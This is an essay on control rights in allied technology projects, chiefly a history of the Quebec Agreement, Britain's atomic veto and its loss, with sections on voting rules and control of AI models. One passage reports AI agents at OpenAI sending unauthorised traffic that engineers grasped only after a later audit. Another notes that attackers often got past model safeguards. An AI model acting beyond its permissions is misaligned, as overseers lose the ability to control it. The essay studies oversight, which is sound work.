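# Who Holds the Off-Switch When Allies Build Strategic Technology Together

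## What it means to hold the off-switch in a joint project

Allied states have sometimes built strategic technology together, including nuclear weapons, fighter aircraft and intelligence networks, and some policy researchers now propose that they do the same with advanced artificial intelligence. Allies usually do this to share costs, or because one has money and factories while another has scientists, raw materials or useful territory. Joint projects face a difficulty that national ones don't, because several governments have, or think they have, a say in when the technology runs, who may use it and who deals with the consequences if it proves dangerous.

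An off-switch in a joint project is any legal or practical power to halt the use, supply or further development of the shared technology. A consent right, or veto, is narrower. It is a partner's agreed right to refuse a particular use, sale or disclosure. A state may hold a treaty right to refuse that it cannot enforce, or have no such right but still be able to halt the project by withholding a part. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against third parties without each other's consent. The agreement also left the heavy burden of production to the United States. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two AI models for all customers worldwide to comply with a US export-control order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Washington had lifted the restrictions by the end of the month (Miller,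 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace this sort of practical power to the shape of networks. Flows of money, goods and data tend to run through a few heavily connected hubs, and a state with political authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. To do either, the state also needs the right domestic institutions. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the jurisdiction and institutions to do both. On the internet, the United States could oblige hub companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut another country off. So a state that seems to hold a practical off-switch may still need a domestic law before it can use it, though allies don't have to sign that law as they would a treaty.

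### Four forms of off-switch

An off-switch takes one of four forms, and a single partner may hold several.

- A legal consent right: a buyer of American missiles needs Washington's agreement before passing them to a third country.
- A physical or coded lock: a permissive action link (PAL) keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the owner state holds.
- Control of supply: the only maker of an aircraft's engine parts can ground a partner's fleet without touching a plane.
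- Control of information: the F-35 fighter needs a package of threat and target data, the mission data file, and whoever compiles the file can decline to update it.

A consent right depends almost entirely on the other side's cooperation. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on vetoes over AI, compares nuclear non-proliferation, research review boards, and export controls. It concludes that a veto works at a definite decision point, such as the transfer of a product or the enrichment of uranium, and only if it is binding and backed by automatic penalties. These conditions are hard for allies to meet because two allied governments rarely have an authority above them that can penalize violations, as a university can when a researcher ignores the review board.

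A lock works without goodwill, but how much control it gives depends on who holds the code. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the United States to fitting such locks on its nuclear weapons in NATO commands. His adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out in the attached memorandum that any level of command could hold the code, down to the American officer with custody of the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock.

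Control of supply and control of information usually take effect more slowly. A partner with full stockrooms can keep flying for a while after a cutoff. A state has operational independence if it can use a system on its own decision, whoever built it. It has supply dependence if the system degrades without a partner's parts, data, updates or maintenance. A supply-dependent state can therefore have operational independence on the first day of a crisis and lose it by the end of the year.

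### Building together, sharing and selling

Which partner holds which switch depends a good deal on the kind of arrangement. In co-development, the partners design and build together, and each has leverage for as long as the others need its money, people or materials. That leverage tends to shrink as the work nears completion. When one state shares a finished system, it keeps ownership and lets an ally host or operate the system. The owner keeps most of the control, and the ally's leverage comes from its territory, bases and crews. In an export sale, the buyer has the most leverage before it signs, while it can still go to another seller.

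The United States guards its position carefully when it sells arms abroad. A foreign government may ask for price and availability data, but the reply is not an offer, according to *LOA Standard Terms And Conditions* (2024), a textbook chapter from DSCU, the Pentagon's school for arms-sales officials. The formal offer is a signed document called the Letter of Offer and Acceptance. The standard terms of the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) let the United States cancel or suspend the sale at any time before delivery, in "unusual and compelling circumstances", when the US national interest requires it. After delivery, that clause gives the seller little control, and its leverage comes instead from supplying spare parts, updates and data.

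### Starting, stopping and counting votes

The power to start and the power to stop are separate, and strengthening one tends to weaken the other. Nuclear strategists call this the always/never dilemma, because weapons should always launch when ordered and never launch without proper authority. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes the trade-off. A government can delegate the ability to launch to lower commanders in advance, which speeds up retaliation but makes unwanted use more likely. Or it can add layers of authorisation, which slow a launch and leave the arsenal more exposed to a first strike. Each ally with a right to refuse adds another layer of authorisation.

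The number of partners who must agree also matters. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) model a group whose members each judge a proposal imperfectly and pass on only a yes or a no. Say each of three partners approves a proposal with probability p, independently of the others. The proposal passes with probability p³ if all must agree, 3p²(1−p) + p³ if a majority decides, and 1 − (1−p)³ if any one partner may go ahead alone. Now suppose that each partner approves 80% of sound proposals and, by mistake, 20% of unsound ones.

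| Rule for starting | Sound proposals that go ahead | Unsound proposals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree | 90% | 10% |
| Any one may start | 99% | 49% |

Unanimity almost never lets a bad proposal through, but it also rejects half the good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that whether this is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the expected loss from unsound proposals (how common they are, times the average loss from each) to the expected gain from sound ones. With the figures in the table, a majority does best when the ratio is between a quarter and four, and unanimity does best above four. A ratio above four is easy to believe for firing a nuclear weapon but much harder to believe for shipping spare parts, so using one voting rule for everything a joint project decides is probably a mistake.

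The same numbers apply in reverse to a halt. Suppose each partner calls for a stop in 80% of dangerous situations and, through false alarm, in 20% of safe ones. If any one of the three may stop the project, it halts in 99% of dangerous situations and 49% of safe ones. If all must agree to stop, it keeps running in about half of the dangerous situations. Requiring everyone's agreement to start therefore guards against a rash beginning, and letting any one partner stop the project guards against a danger that most of them have missed. Both rules also prevent some useful operation. A majority rule guards against a single reckless or obstructive partner but does not protect a partner whom the other two outvote, which may be the case that matters most to a small ally.

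False alarms also accumulate, because partners can call a stop for as long as the system runs. If far more careful partners each call a needless halt in only 5% of monthly reviews, a rule that any one may stop the system gives an 84% chance of at least one needless shutdown over a year, while a majority rule gives about 8%. A partner that cannot make up its mind blocks a start that needs everyone's agreement, but does not halt a system already running.

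Letting anyone start alone also causes problems. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each member of a well-meaning group may act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everybody. In the paper's model, a single agent misjudges a moderately harmful initiative as beneficial about 16% of the time. With four such agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. If every member has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides instead, and the paper gives the UN Security Council as an example. It recommends that members hold back from acting or vetoing alone, but this remedy has weaker support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, quotes the paper's own concession that history does not clearly confirm the remedy's value.

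This arithmetic holds only if the partners want the same thing and make their mistakes independently. Allies often do neither. They read much of the same intelligence, so three approvals may be worth little more than one. A government may also use its veto to serve national interests unrelated to safety.

Partners also need a default for when they cannot agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for controls on AI chips, considers letting a set number of approvers change the rules without giving each one a veto. An outvoted state could fall back on a baseline that always permits small-scale computing. The proposal concedes that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

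### Four safety duties

Safety responsibility consists of four duties, which are to test a system, warn partners of its dangers, halt it when it is unsafe, and pay for accidents. One partner need not hold all four, because each has different requirements. Testing requires access to the design, laboratories and skilled staff, so it tends to fall to the lead nation, the partner with most of the money, facilities or design authority. Warning requires knowledge and permission to share it, which secrecy rules may deny. Halting requires one of the four switches. Who pays depends on the contract, or on whose citizens live near the runway. DSCA's *Basic Retransfer Assurances and Foreign Military Sales Case Standard Terms and Conditions* sets terms for equipment that a lead nation passes on to other states. It puts the American right to suspend a sale in one article, and indemnification and the assumption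 of risks in another.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in the AI industry. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. The paper distinguishes technical control, whether anyone can in fact stop the system, from institutional control, whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. The paper is more a case for reform than an empirical study, but an incident it recounts shows why the distinction is useful. Engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's own AI agents in May 2026, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Presumably they could have halted those agents at any point in between, had they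 known there was a reason to.

### Training, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one by running a learning program on enormous amounts of text and other data. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output is good. Progress has come from more computing power, better algorithms and larger, better datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international scientific review. The computing power sits in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips, and is very expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Few allied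 governments could spend that much on their own.

A trained model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Most users of the leading models have only hosted access, meaning the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can end this access at once, for one customer or for everybody. This is control of supply, one of the four forms of off-switch, but a ministry that loses access to a hosted model has no stockpile to draw on, such as the spare parts that may keep a squadron flying for months after a cutoff.

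Some developers publish their models' weights instead, and then nobody can recall the copies. Misuse also becomes harder to prevent and trace, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put these open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An ally that loses access to a hosted model can therefore fall back on an older or weaker open-weight one if it has the computers and staff to run it, though this might not help much in a fast-moving cyber crisis.

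Before a release, developers and outside testers attack the model's safeguards to find ways round them. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The same update found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards around half the time. Developers therefore also monitor the model after release, which they can do properly only while it stays on computers they can watch. Testing a model doesn't give the tester the power to stop it. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both probed the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 shutdown, before Anthropic launched it, but an American order took it offline.

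### Four questions and a handful of cases

There are four questions to answer about a joint project: who could start the technology, who could stop it, who was responsible for each safety duty, and what happened when the partners disagreed. Each question needs two answers, one from the text of the agreement and one from what a partner could actually have done alone.

The wartime atomic bomb, American nuclear weapons in Europe, Britain's submarine missiles, jointly built fighters, the F-35 and the intelligence alliances suit these questions. The stakes were high enough that the partners cared who had control, and enough of the record is public to compare the agreed terms with what happened. The cases also differ in how many partners they had, whether the partners were roughly equal or one nation dominated, and whether they involved co-development, sharing or export.

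These are still only a handful of famous cases. Farrell and Newman chose two cases and aimed only to test whether their argument was plausible, and a few alliances cannot support much more than that. Joint projects that ended quietly in committee, or in which nobody tried to use a veto, leave less of a record than those that ended in a public quarrel. The United States or Britain took part in nearly all of these cases, often together, so some of what looks like a general pattern may be particular to their unusually close relationship. The cases are also not independent, since governments that had lost one argument over control remembered it in the next negotiation. Hardware is also an imperfect guide to software, because a partner that got hold of a set of model weights could copy them overnight, which it could not do with a bomber.

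## The Quebec Agreement and the wartime atomic bomb

Britain led the United States in atomic bomb research in 1941 but was the junior partner two years later. That reversal explains most of the terms of the agreement the two governments signed at Quebec in August 1943.

### How Britain lost its lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Other physicists had assumed it would take tons. A committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, investigated and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, though the work might be beyond Britain's resources.

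The British papers had little effect in Washington at first, partly because the American official who received them had locked them in a safe. The final report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the American wartime research office, on 3 October 1941. Within a week he had Roosevelt's commitment to a larger and faster American programme. On 11 October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even conduct them jointly.

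Britain never got an offer that good again. Churchill took until December to reply, and then promised collaboration only in general terms. British officials doubted American security, although a Soviet agent, John Cairncross, had already given Moscow the MAUD report. They also worried that the United States would retreat into isolation after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* (2013) treats the slow reply as a serious mistake. It is hard to disagree, because the MAUD Committee had itself concluded that full-scale plants would have to be in America. Britain's lead in ideas would be worth less once the Americans started building.

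An American physicist recalled that Mark Oliphant, visiting from Britain in 1941, said a bomb would cost $25 million. By December 1942, Vannevar Bush put the cost of the whole American programme at around $400 million. Churchill had discussed the work with Roosevelt at Hyde Park, New York, that June and believed they had agreed to share it. But the *Editorial Note* on the talks from the US State Department's Office of the Historian says that nobody has found an official account of their substance. When American officials restricted the exchange of information six months after the talks, the British had no written agreement to show them.

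### The information cut-off of January 1943

Bush argued for narrowing American sharing of atomic information with Britain in the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), a paper for the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff. He wrote that the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to win the war they were both fighting. The British had told him that neither Britain nor Canada could build the production plants, so he concluded that American plant designs couldn't help Britain in this war and that withholding them would not be unfair.

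Bush set out three options: stop all exchange, share everything, or share only what the recipient could use at once. He recommended the third, and Roosevelt approved it. The British learned of the new rules in January 1943. In his paper, Bush explained what the new rules would mean in each field.

| Field | What Britain could still receive |
|---|---|
| Separating uranium by electromagnets | Nothing, because Britain was not working on it |
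| Separating uranium by diffusion, as a gas | Full exchange with the American firms building the plant |
| Plutonium, a man-made bomb material, and heavy water, used in some reactors | Scientific research but no plant designs |
| Bomb design | Nothing |

Diffusion was the one open field, where British work could still help the American engineers. In a telegram of 16 February, published by the Office of the Historian, Churchill complained to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins that the American War Department was asking for British results while refusing to share any of its own.

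Bush had also worked out what Britain and Canada could do in return. Losing the British diffusion work would hinder the Americans "somewhat". Losing a team of heavy-water experts who were then moving to Canada would not be fatal. Canada might also hold back heavy water from its plant at Trail, British Columbia. That would slow the programme but not cripple it, because the Americans planned to make four to ten times as much themselves by January 1944. Bush was least sure about uranium ore. In one part of the report he counted enough ore in hand or on the way for the whole military programme, but in another he declined to guess whether the United States could manage without Canada. Canada controlled the materials whose loss was most worrying, and Britain could use them as leverage only if Canada agreed.

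Secrecy was the main argument for cutting the British off, but Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, notes that Bush and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, also suspected the British of looking ahead to post-war commerce and prestige. The British were suspicious too. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Hopkins told the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, that some American officials who expected to return to big business wanted to keep commercial control of atomic energy for themselves.

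Churchill spent the spring asking for the exchange to resume and was politely put off. Hopkins (1943), in *The President's Special Assistant (Hopkins) to the British Foreign Secretary (Eden)*, promised a full telegram the following Monday but apparently never sent it. In May Churchill arrived in Washington with studies of an independent British bomb. The threat was weak because Britain had already said, and Bush had recorded, that it could not build the plants in wartime.

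Roosevelt settled the matter himself. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* gives the sequence. On 20 July 1943 Hopkins advised him to honour his commitment to Churchill, and the same day he instructed Bush to renew the full exchange. Conant was still objecting ten days later. By then Churchill had sent a draft agreement, and in early August Bush and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, traded revisions. The resulting text was narrower than Roosevelt's instruction. It left plant designs to later arrangements, and in it Britain renounced commercial rights. Seven months without information had made Churchill willing to accept conditions for access that Roosevelt had offered unconditionally in 1941.

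### The agreement, clause by clause

The *Quebec Agreement* is about a page long. In its first clause, Britain and the United States promise not to use the bomb against each other. In principle this protected Britain more, because only the United States was about to have any bombs, but the promise was unlikely to stop a government prepared to attack its ally.

On paper, the second clause gave Britain a veto, with no expiry date, over any American use of the bomb against a third country. In exchange, the United States got a veto over British use, though Britain had no bombs. But the clause set no procedure for consent, leaving unclear who spoke for each government, how long a reply could take, and whether consent could cover a whole war or only one target. The preamble also refers to safety "in the present War", which later gave American officials grounds to treat the whole agreement as a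 wartime one. Britain also had no physical means of enforcing its veto, since American crews would carry the bombs in American aircraft.

The third clause forbade either country to pass information to anyone else without the other's agreement, but it bound Britain more tightly. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) points out that Britain had a liberal technology-sharing agreement with the Soviet Union and the United States did not. The British team also included French scientists with important patents. If Britain broke the clause, the Americans could cut off information again, as they had in January, while Britain had no penalty of similar weight to use against the Americans.

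The fourth clause was openly unequal. The President would set the terms for any post-war industrial or commercial benefit to Britain, and Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered fair. This addressed Bush's and Conant's suspicions, but Britain could only appeal to the President's sense of fairness. The clause made no provision for Britain building its own reactors anyway, so a president who wanted to stop it would have had to withhold knowledge or ore.

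In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush recalled that he had advised Roosevelt only on wartime exchange and had expressly said he was not advising on Churchill's other points. Roosevelt therefore accepted a British veto over the bomb without advice from Bush, who chaired the committee overseeing it.

### The Combined Policy Committee

The fifth clause set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington. Its first members were three Americans (the Secretary of War, Bush and Conant), two Britons (Field Marshal Sir John Dill and the minister J. J. Llewellin) and one Canadian (the minister C. D. Howe). The committee would agree the programme of work in the two countries, keep it under review, share out scarce materials and plant, and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. It had no voting rule, and each government kept control of its own members, so neither the American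 half of the committee nor the British and Canadian half could impose a decision on the other.

Canada had a seat because of what it contributed, but it did not sign the agreement. Its partners could use the bomb without its consent, even though Canadian ore and heavy water had given Bush the most trouble in December.

The same clause set the rules for sharing information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would share everything. Scientists would share research with those working on the same part of the problem. Sharing information about the design and operation of large plants would depend on "ad hoc arrangements" that the committee approved. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American programme, used those words to control what the British learned about making bomb material, as his biographer Robert Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article.

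The British had much more access than under the January rules, but it was uneven. They had previously been allowed to learn nothing about Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, but now they sent a delegation there. They remained almost entirely shut out of Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, visited it once. Groves also largely excluded the Canadian laboratories from American information. The British generally got access where their scientists could speed up work on the bomb, but not where they would mainly have learned how to build a plant of their own.

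### Safety, security and Klaus Fuchs

The agreement has no clause on accidents, which American officials had already discussed among themselves. In his December 1942 report, Bush doubted that the plutonium reactors should be near Knoxville, Tennessee, and suggested an isolated place where only the plant's workers would be in danger. He warned of a very slight chance that an accident would destroy all life over a large area of unknown size. He also expected injury claims many years later that the government would find hard to disprove. He therefore asked the President to let the government cover its contractors against any loss, injury or death connected with the work.

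The United States tested the plants, could shut them down and would pay for accidents. British scientists helped with the experimental work at Los Alamos, but they made only one visit to Hanford between them, so they were in no position to warn anyone about it. The arrangement at least placed the consequences of a badly chosen site on the country that chose it, whose own citizens lived nearby.

The two governments divided control over security. Groves controlled the sites and decided who could see what inside them, but the British government chose and vouched for the members of its own mission. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked with Peierls in Birmingham. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb and confessed to British investigators in 1950. Groves wrote in his memoirs that he had relied on British assurances about Fuchs.

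Conant had wanted to keep the British out because secrets would be harder to control, and Wellerstein judges that Fuchs proved him exactly right. Wellerstein also points out that the British delegation, including Fuchs, made major contributions to building the bomb. Excluding the British would have kept out the most valuable wartime spy, but it would not have stopped the leaks, because Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, were Americans.

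The agreement barred each government from passing on information but did not say who had to investigate the people handling it, so it was unclear which government was responsible for Fuchs. Groves could have insisted on his own checks, but that would have meant a quarrel with an ally whose scientists he had orders to admit. Britain had the records and the duty to check them, but the secrets at risk were largely American.

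### Uranium ore

The two governments set up the Combined Development Trust on 13 June 1944, under the Policy Committee, to buy uranium ore together. Hymans describes its aim as buying up the world's supply of uranium, along with thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. The richest uranium mine was in the Belgian Congo. Belgium's government was in exile in London, and British investors held a large minority stake in the company that owned the mine. These ties made Britain useful to the Americans for more than its scientists.

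Uranium ore was Britain's strongest practical source of leverage because the Americans could not easily replace it with more money or engineers. This leverage was still fairly weak during the war, when the Americans had already secured what they thought they needed for the first bombs. It grew afterwards, as both countries planned for years of production. When the British announced that they would build a reactor, an American official immediately assumed that they would ask to change the agreed division of raw materials, according to Policy Committee minutes from later in 1945 published by the Office of the Historian.

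Arneson reports in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, that the two countries split new ore equally from July 1946. Britain had no large programme to use its half, so ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. The McMahon Act, an American secrecy law passed that summer, ended most of the exchange of knowledge but did not reduce the American need for ore. Hymans credits joint control of the Trust with keeping the atomic relationship alive after that. Britain could not enforce the veto over the bomb that the Quebec Agreement had given it, but the Trust, a purchasing arrangement set up ten months later, gave it a share of the ore that American officials had to bargain for.

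### The Hyde Park aide-memoire

Several of Churchill's advisers hoped to use Britain's position before anyone had a bomb. In March 1944 Anderson told him that the world would get either international control of atomic energy or an arms race with the Soviet Union. Anderson wanted to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's pleas to tell more people.

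Anderson's circle then arranged for Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, to put the case to Churchill in person. They met on 16 May, and Bohr later said that Churchill had scolded him and Lord Cherwell, the prime minister's scientific adviser, like two schoolboys. Bohr saw Roosevelt in August and came away encouraged, but in September Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park and rejected the idea.

They recorded their conclusions in a three-paragraph aide-memoire, a written note of a conversation, which is reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. In the first paragraph, they rejected an international agreement and said that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". In the second, they promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes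 after the defeat of Japan, until both governments agreed to end it. This was what Britain most wanted, and it went well beyond the wartime exchange agreed at Quebec. In the third, they ordered enquiries into Bohr in case he leaked information to the Russians, at a time when Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy, had been at Los Alamos for about a month.

The second paragraph was worth very little after Roosevelt died in April 1945. The two leaders had only initialled the note, and Roosevelt had not consulted the officials who would have to carry it out. In a memorandum to Conant of 25 September 1944, Bush was alarmed that the President seemed to have settled post-war relations with only Cherwell present as a technical adviser. Ruane's *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war* states that Roosevelt told nobody about the note. After his death, responsible American officials had no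 authenticated text of it. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one, and Churchill sent him a photograph of it that a trusted officer had flown out (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

Ruane says that British officials also learned, to their dismay, that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor. It was somewhat stronger in form than the aide-memoire. Both leaders had signed it, it had created a working committee, and UK Parliament's *Quebec* treaty list shows it in force from the day it was signed. But Roosevelt had never submitted it to the Senate, and Truman could decide how far to honor it.

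### Consent to bombing Japan

The consent clause had one real test. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, who now represented Britain on the Policy Committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb. According to Hymans, Anderson asked Churchill for his views on 2 May and got a short reply on 21 May. Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day, and Churchill returned them with small changes on 18 June. Wilson asked for final confirmation on 28 June, and Churchill initialled it on 1 July (Ruane gives 2 July).

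The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record British consent in a few lines. Wilson stated that his government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee "took note". The consent named no target, date or number of bombs, so it covered any target in Japan, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then, Ruane writes, the Americans had chosen the first target on their own. The published extracts devote more space to the next item, what to tell Stalin, than to whether to drop the bomb.

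Historians disagree about why Britain agreed so easily to the bomb's use. John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, Britain's official historians, thought that British leaders knew their opinion counted for little in the Pacific war and hoped that agreeing readily would bring post-war cooperation. In *A World Destroyed*, Martin Sherwin argues that Churchill stressed wartime use because the war was his best argument for collaboration, but was also thinking of the bomb's later value against the Soviet Union. Hymans rejects both accounts and argues that Churchill mostly failed to understand what the bomb was until he read the full report of the first test on 22 July, three weeks after approving the bomb's use.

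Hymans's best evidence is the slow paperwork, which suggests that Churchill was not rushing to seize a revolutionary weapon. But Churchill was also dealing with the German surrender and a general election, held the day after the committee met. Hymans concedes that there is very little solid proof of Churchill's motives before the Potsdam summit that July. He is more convincing about the people around Churchill. Halifax went to Stimson on his own initiative to raise the idea of giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Anderson and Cherwell had doubts too. Almost nobody else knew enough to have doubts, and the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* notes that no Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in any nuclear decision before Clement Attlee became prime minister.

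British consent was probably a real decision in law. A footnote to the Office of the Historian's edition of the minutes treats British concurrence as required by the agreement, and American officials did ask and wait for an answer. Ruane, however, calls the request more a diplomatic courtesy than the acknowledgement of an obligation. In practice, if Churchill had refused, the United States would still have had the bombs, the aircraft and the island base, and Hymans finds it hard to imagine that Britain could have vetoed a determined American decision. Truman later wrote that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb "was up to me", as quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*.

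Even a partner that cannot block a decision can ask for something when its consent is sought, such as a warning to Japan or a say in the target. At Potsdam on 18 July, Churchill urged Truman to soften the demand for unconditional surrender so that Japan might give up sooner, but Truman dismissed the idea. Churchill had already initialled Britain's consent to the bomb's use two weeks earlier, relying on his own judgement and getting nothing in return.

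Churchill told Parliament in August 1945 that he and Truman had taken the decision to use the bomb at Potsdam. By the time the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, on 6 August, he had lost the election and Attlee was prime minister. By his own account, Attlee had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon when he took over. *What's the context* (2015), by British government historians, says that he was content to issue a statement Churchill had drafted. On 9 August a British scientist and a British officer flew in the observation plane behind the aircraft that bombed Nagasaki.

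## How Britain lost its veto over the American bomb

The Quebec Agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor, so Attlee needed new promises from Truman after the war. R. Gordon Arneson, who worked on the War Department's atomic papers in 1945, recalled that Bush, Conant and others worried that Roosevelt had exceeded his war powers by signing the agreement (Johnson, 1989, *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*).

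### The November 1945 papers

Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, met Truman in Washington in November 1945, and the three leaders issued two papers. In the public one, dated 15 November, they proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They also said they would not share specialised knowledge of practical uses until there were enforceable safeguards acceptable to all nations, according to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. In the private one, signed the next day, they declared that the three countries wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They kept the Combined Policy Committee and the ore-buying Trust, and asked the committee to work out the details.

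The two papers were compatible only if the first was about the rest of the world and the second was about the three partners, which is how Attlee read them. But neither paper defined "full and effective", and the Americans already read the phrase narrowly at the time. A longer memorandum that officials drafted at the same time kept the exchange of basic science but limited the exchange of engineering data. Arneson remembered General Groves sending him and a colleague to negotiate at the British Embassy with the instruction "don't give an inch, but be polite about it".

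Truman had not consulted the Senate either. When he read out the public declaration, Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, walked out and refused to stay for photographs.

### Washington's narrow reading

The Combined Policy Committee then considered a draft to replace the Quebec Agreement. The draft would give each country the information its own programme required. American members raised Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which obliges states to register and publish their agreements. Meanwhile Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials did not want such plants in a country so exposed to attack. In April 1946 the British offered to record the terms in the committee's minutes instead of making a formal agreement. The Americans replied that even this would change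 the Quebec arrangement and so would need to be registered.

Attlee protested to Truman that Britain had given up building its own plants during the war and so was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. According to Arneson's later State Department memorandum, Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant supplying designs for a plutonium reactor. Papers Past's *CONTROL OF ATOMIC WEAPONS*, a 1956 press report, says Attlee answered that the British had made their plans for large plants clear in the committee discussions. Both men could have been right, since those discussions took place after Truman had signed.

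King was the third signatory and might have settled the argument. Attlee urged him to take a strong position, but he declined. His embassy sent a letter saying only that Canada had always given the Americans full information. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, described the letter as a way to avoid interpreting the text. Canada had good relations with Washington and little reason to risk them for a British reactor.

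### The McMahon Act

Congress settled the matter while the governments were still arguing. It passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The act transferred the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered information on atomic weapons, the materials that fuel them and the use of those materials to produce power. Section 10 prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

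Most members of Congress did not know that they were overriding a promise to Britain. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, dates Congress's first learning of the consent clause to May 1947, nine months after the Act. Secrecy had protected the Quebec Agreement from attack in the Senate, but it also gave nobody in Congress a reason to propose an exemption for Britain. Truman's officials had both a reason and the agreement's text. Attlee had also written to Truman after the Senate passed the bill, urging him to keep the cooperation strong, according to a summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

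### The senators find out

The Act required the Commission to keep a new Joint Committee of Congress fully informed about atomic energy. In December 1946 David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, asked the State Department to tell the committee about the British arrangements. He soon asked again, but nothing happened until the spring.

On 5 May 1947 Commission officials told the committee that half of the Belgian Congo's uranium ore was going to Britain, although American plants needed it. Connally was astonished to learn that the British knew how to make a bomb. A week later Acheson told the members about the consent clause. Arneson recalled that there was an uproar and several members walked out. Hewlett and Duncan write that Vandenberg and his fellow Republican Bourke Hickenlooper, the committee's chairman, were "shocked and outraged".

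The two senators wanted Britain to surrender its share of the ore in return for American financial help. The diplomat George Kennan objected that if such a trade became known, the outcry might wreck both the aid programme and the ore deal. The administration agreed to keep the subjects apart, but Vandenberg continued to link them. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that in November he told officials he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if they failed to get what they wanted. When talks with the British and Canadians opened on 10 December, the Under Secretary of State, Robert Lovett, warned them that Congress might intervene if the three countries couldn't agree.

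### The modus vivendi of January 1948

The Combined Policy Committee approved the new terms on 7 January 1948.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb against a third country | Each government needed the other's consent | Neither needed consent |
| New ore from the Belgian Congo | Equal shares | All to the United States in 1948 and 1949 |
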